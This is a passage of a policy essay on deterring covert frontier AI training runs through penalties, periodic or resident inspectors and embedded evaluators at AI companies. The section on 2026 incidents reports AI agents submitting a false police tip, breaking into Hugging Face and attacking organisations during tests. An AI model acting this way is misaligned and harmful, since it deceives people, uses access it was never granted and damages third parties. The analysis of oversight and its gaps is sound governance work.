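Damage to a company's reputation could cost it much more than the fine. If exposure cut a $500 billion company's value by 5%, its owners would lose $25 billion. If the company kept the model, worth $10 billion, the net loss would be $15 billion and b would be 1.5. The inspector could then deter a one-month run with slightly more than a 40% chance of a visit each month, or about five visits a year, which is within the range of an ordinary inspection budget.

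This loss depends mostly on the size of the company, as the EU's fine does, and nobody knows whether it would be 5%. A secret model that turned out to be very good might even impress investors. The loss also depends on the public finding out. Illinois requires companies to publish their audit reports, but they can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, and a company could argue that both exceptions cover an unannounced model.

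### What happened after the incidents of 2026

In the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, AI agents did things their developers hadn't intended. No company was trying to conceal a training run, but the incidents give some idea of how quickly unwanted activity is discovered.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described this and other cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

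A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, so if detection took two months, the run could finish a month before anyone noticed. A large training run is much more conspicuous than one message on a website, since it occupies a whole data centre. But the developer in this case had full access to its own systems and no inspector to evade. An outsider looking for something the developer has deliberately hidden would have neither advantage.

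Regulators took longer to respond. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes two more serious cases from the same summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

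As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations. Bloomberg's sources expected them that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, the companies will have at least 21 days to respond before any fine. A developer that started a three-month run on the day of OpenAI's disclosure would have finished it well before December.

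The Commission may also lack the authority to act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The outcome matters for covert training because a developer could describe a secret, unreleased model as research. If the exemption covered such a model, the developer would have broken no European rule, and b would have no meaning.

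### Evaluators who stay

With a penalty ratio of 0.06, an inspector would need a 94% chance of catching a one-month run to deter it, even if the inspector could take the model away. That would require visits almost every month, which is little different from staying permanently. Two companies have begun to let outsiders stay, although on the companies' own terms.

An earlier arrangement was closer to a periodic inspection. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed several companies. Each company provided its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which unpublished facts could appear, and METR intends to repeat the exercise from time to time. The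 review covers whole companies instead of single models, so a company can't avoid it by not releasing anything. However, the reviewers see the most capable model only if the company truthfully identifies it.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

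In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A resident inspector doesn't use up a budget of inspections by being present, so the developer can't count how many are left or wait for a safe month. There is also no inspection schedule to design. Deterrence depends on how likely the resident inspector is to notice a run while it is going on.

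A resident inspector who often misses things can be more useful than an excellent inspector who rarely visits. Suppose the resident has only a 20% chance of noticing a covert run in any given month. A three-month run then escapes with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and a penalty slightly larger than the reward deters it. An inspector who never misses anything but visits only once a year, in a random month, catches the same run 25% of the time, so deterring it takes a penalty three times the reward.

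This assumes that the resident has a new chance to notice the run each month. If the developer keeps the run on a separate network that the resident can't see, the chance may be zero every month. The resident also has to be free to report what it finds. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI study the risks of the companies' models, not whether the companies have declared all their training, and their findings are published but don't automatically lead to a penalty. Current state fines are too small to make a $10 billion run unprofitable, even if a resident noticed everything and reported it at once.

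### Inspectors inside every laboratory

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, want governments to make this kind of access general practice. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's frontier companies. The inspectors would be free to walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

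The proposal is attractive because it needs no new technology. AI companies already record most of what their researchers do, so inspectors could use the companies' own monitoring systems. They could look first at the jobs using the most computation and have AI agents search the rest for anything suspicious. Choussat and Khoja think this would make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

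That seems right for a company whose own government wants it to comply. It is less convincing for a state that is helping its companies cheat, because the inspectors would mostly be reading records that the inspected side produced. They would need an independent measurement to check those records against, such as a power meter on the building.

Inspectors inside known laboratories also can't see a run elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja reply that chip production is so concentrated that the two countries could count the chips and compare the total with what each laboratory declares. This should work better for chips not yet made than for smuggled chips already in circulation.

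Secrecy is probably the greatest obstacle. Choussat and Khoja argue that the companies would lose little, because staff change jobs, researchers talk and foreign intelligence services can already steal most of what they want. They also point out that Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads for decades. But the treaties strictly limited what those inspectors could see, and reading a company's messages is far more intrusive. A government might agree to it if it thought its rival already knew most of its companies' secrets, or if it feared an unmonitored race more than the loss of those secrets.

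A government could try the idea at home first, where it can compel access without a rival's consent. It could also give its inspectors a legal duty, which the current residents lack, to report an undeclared run to an authority that can take the model away.
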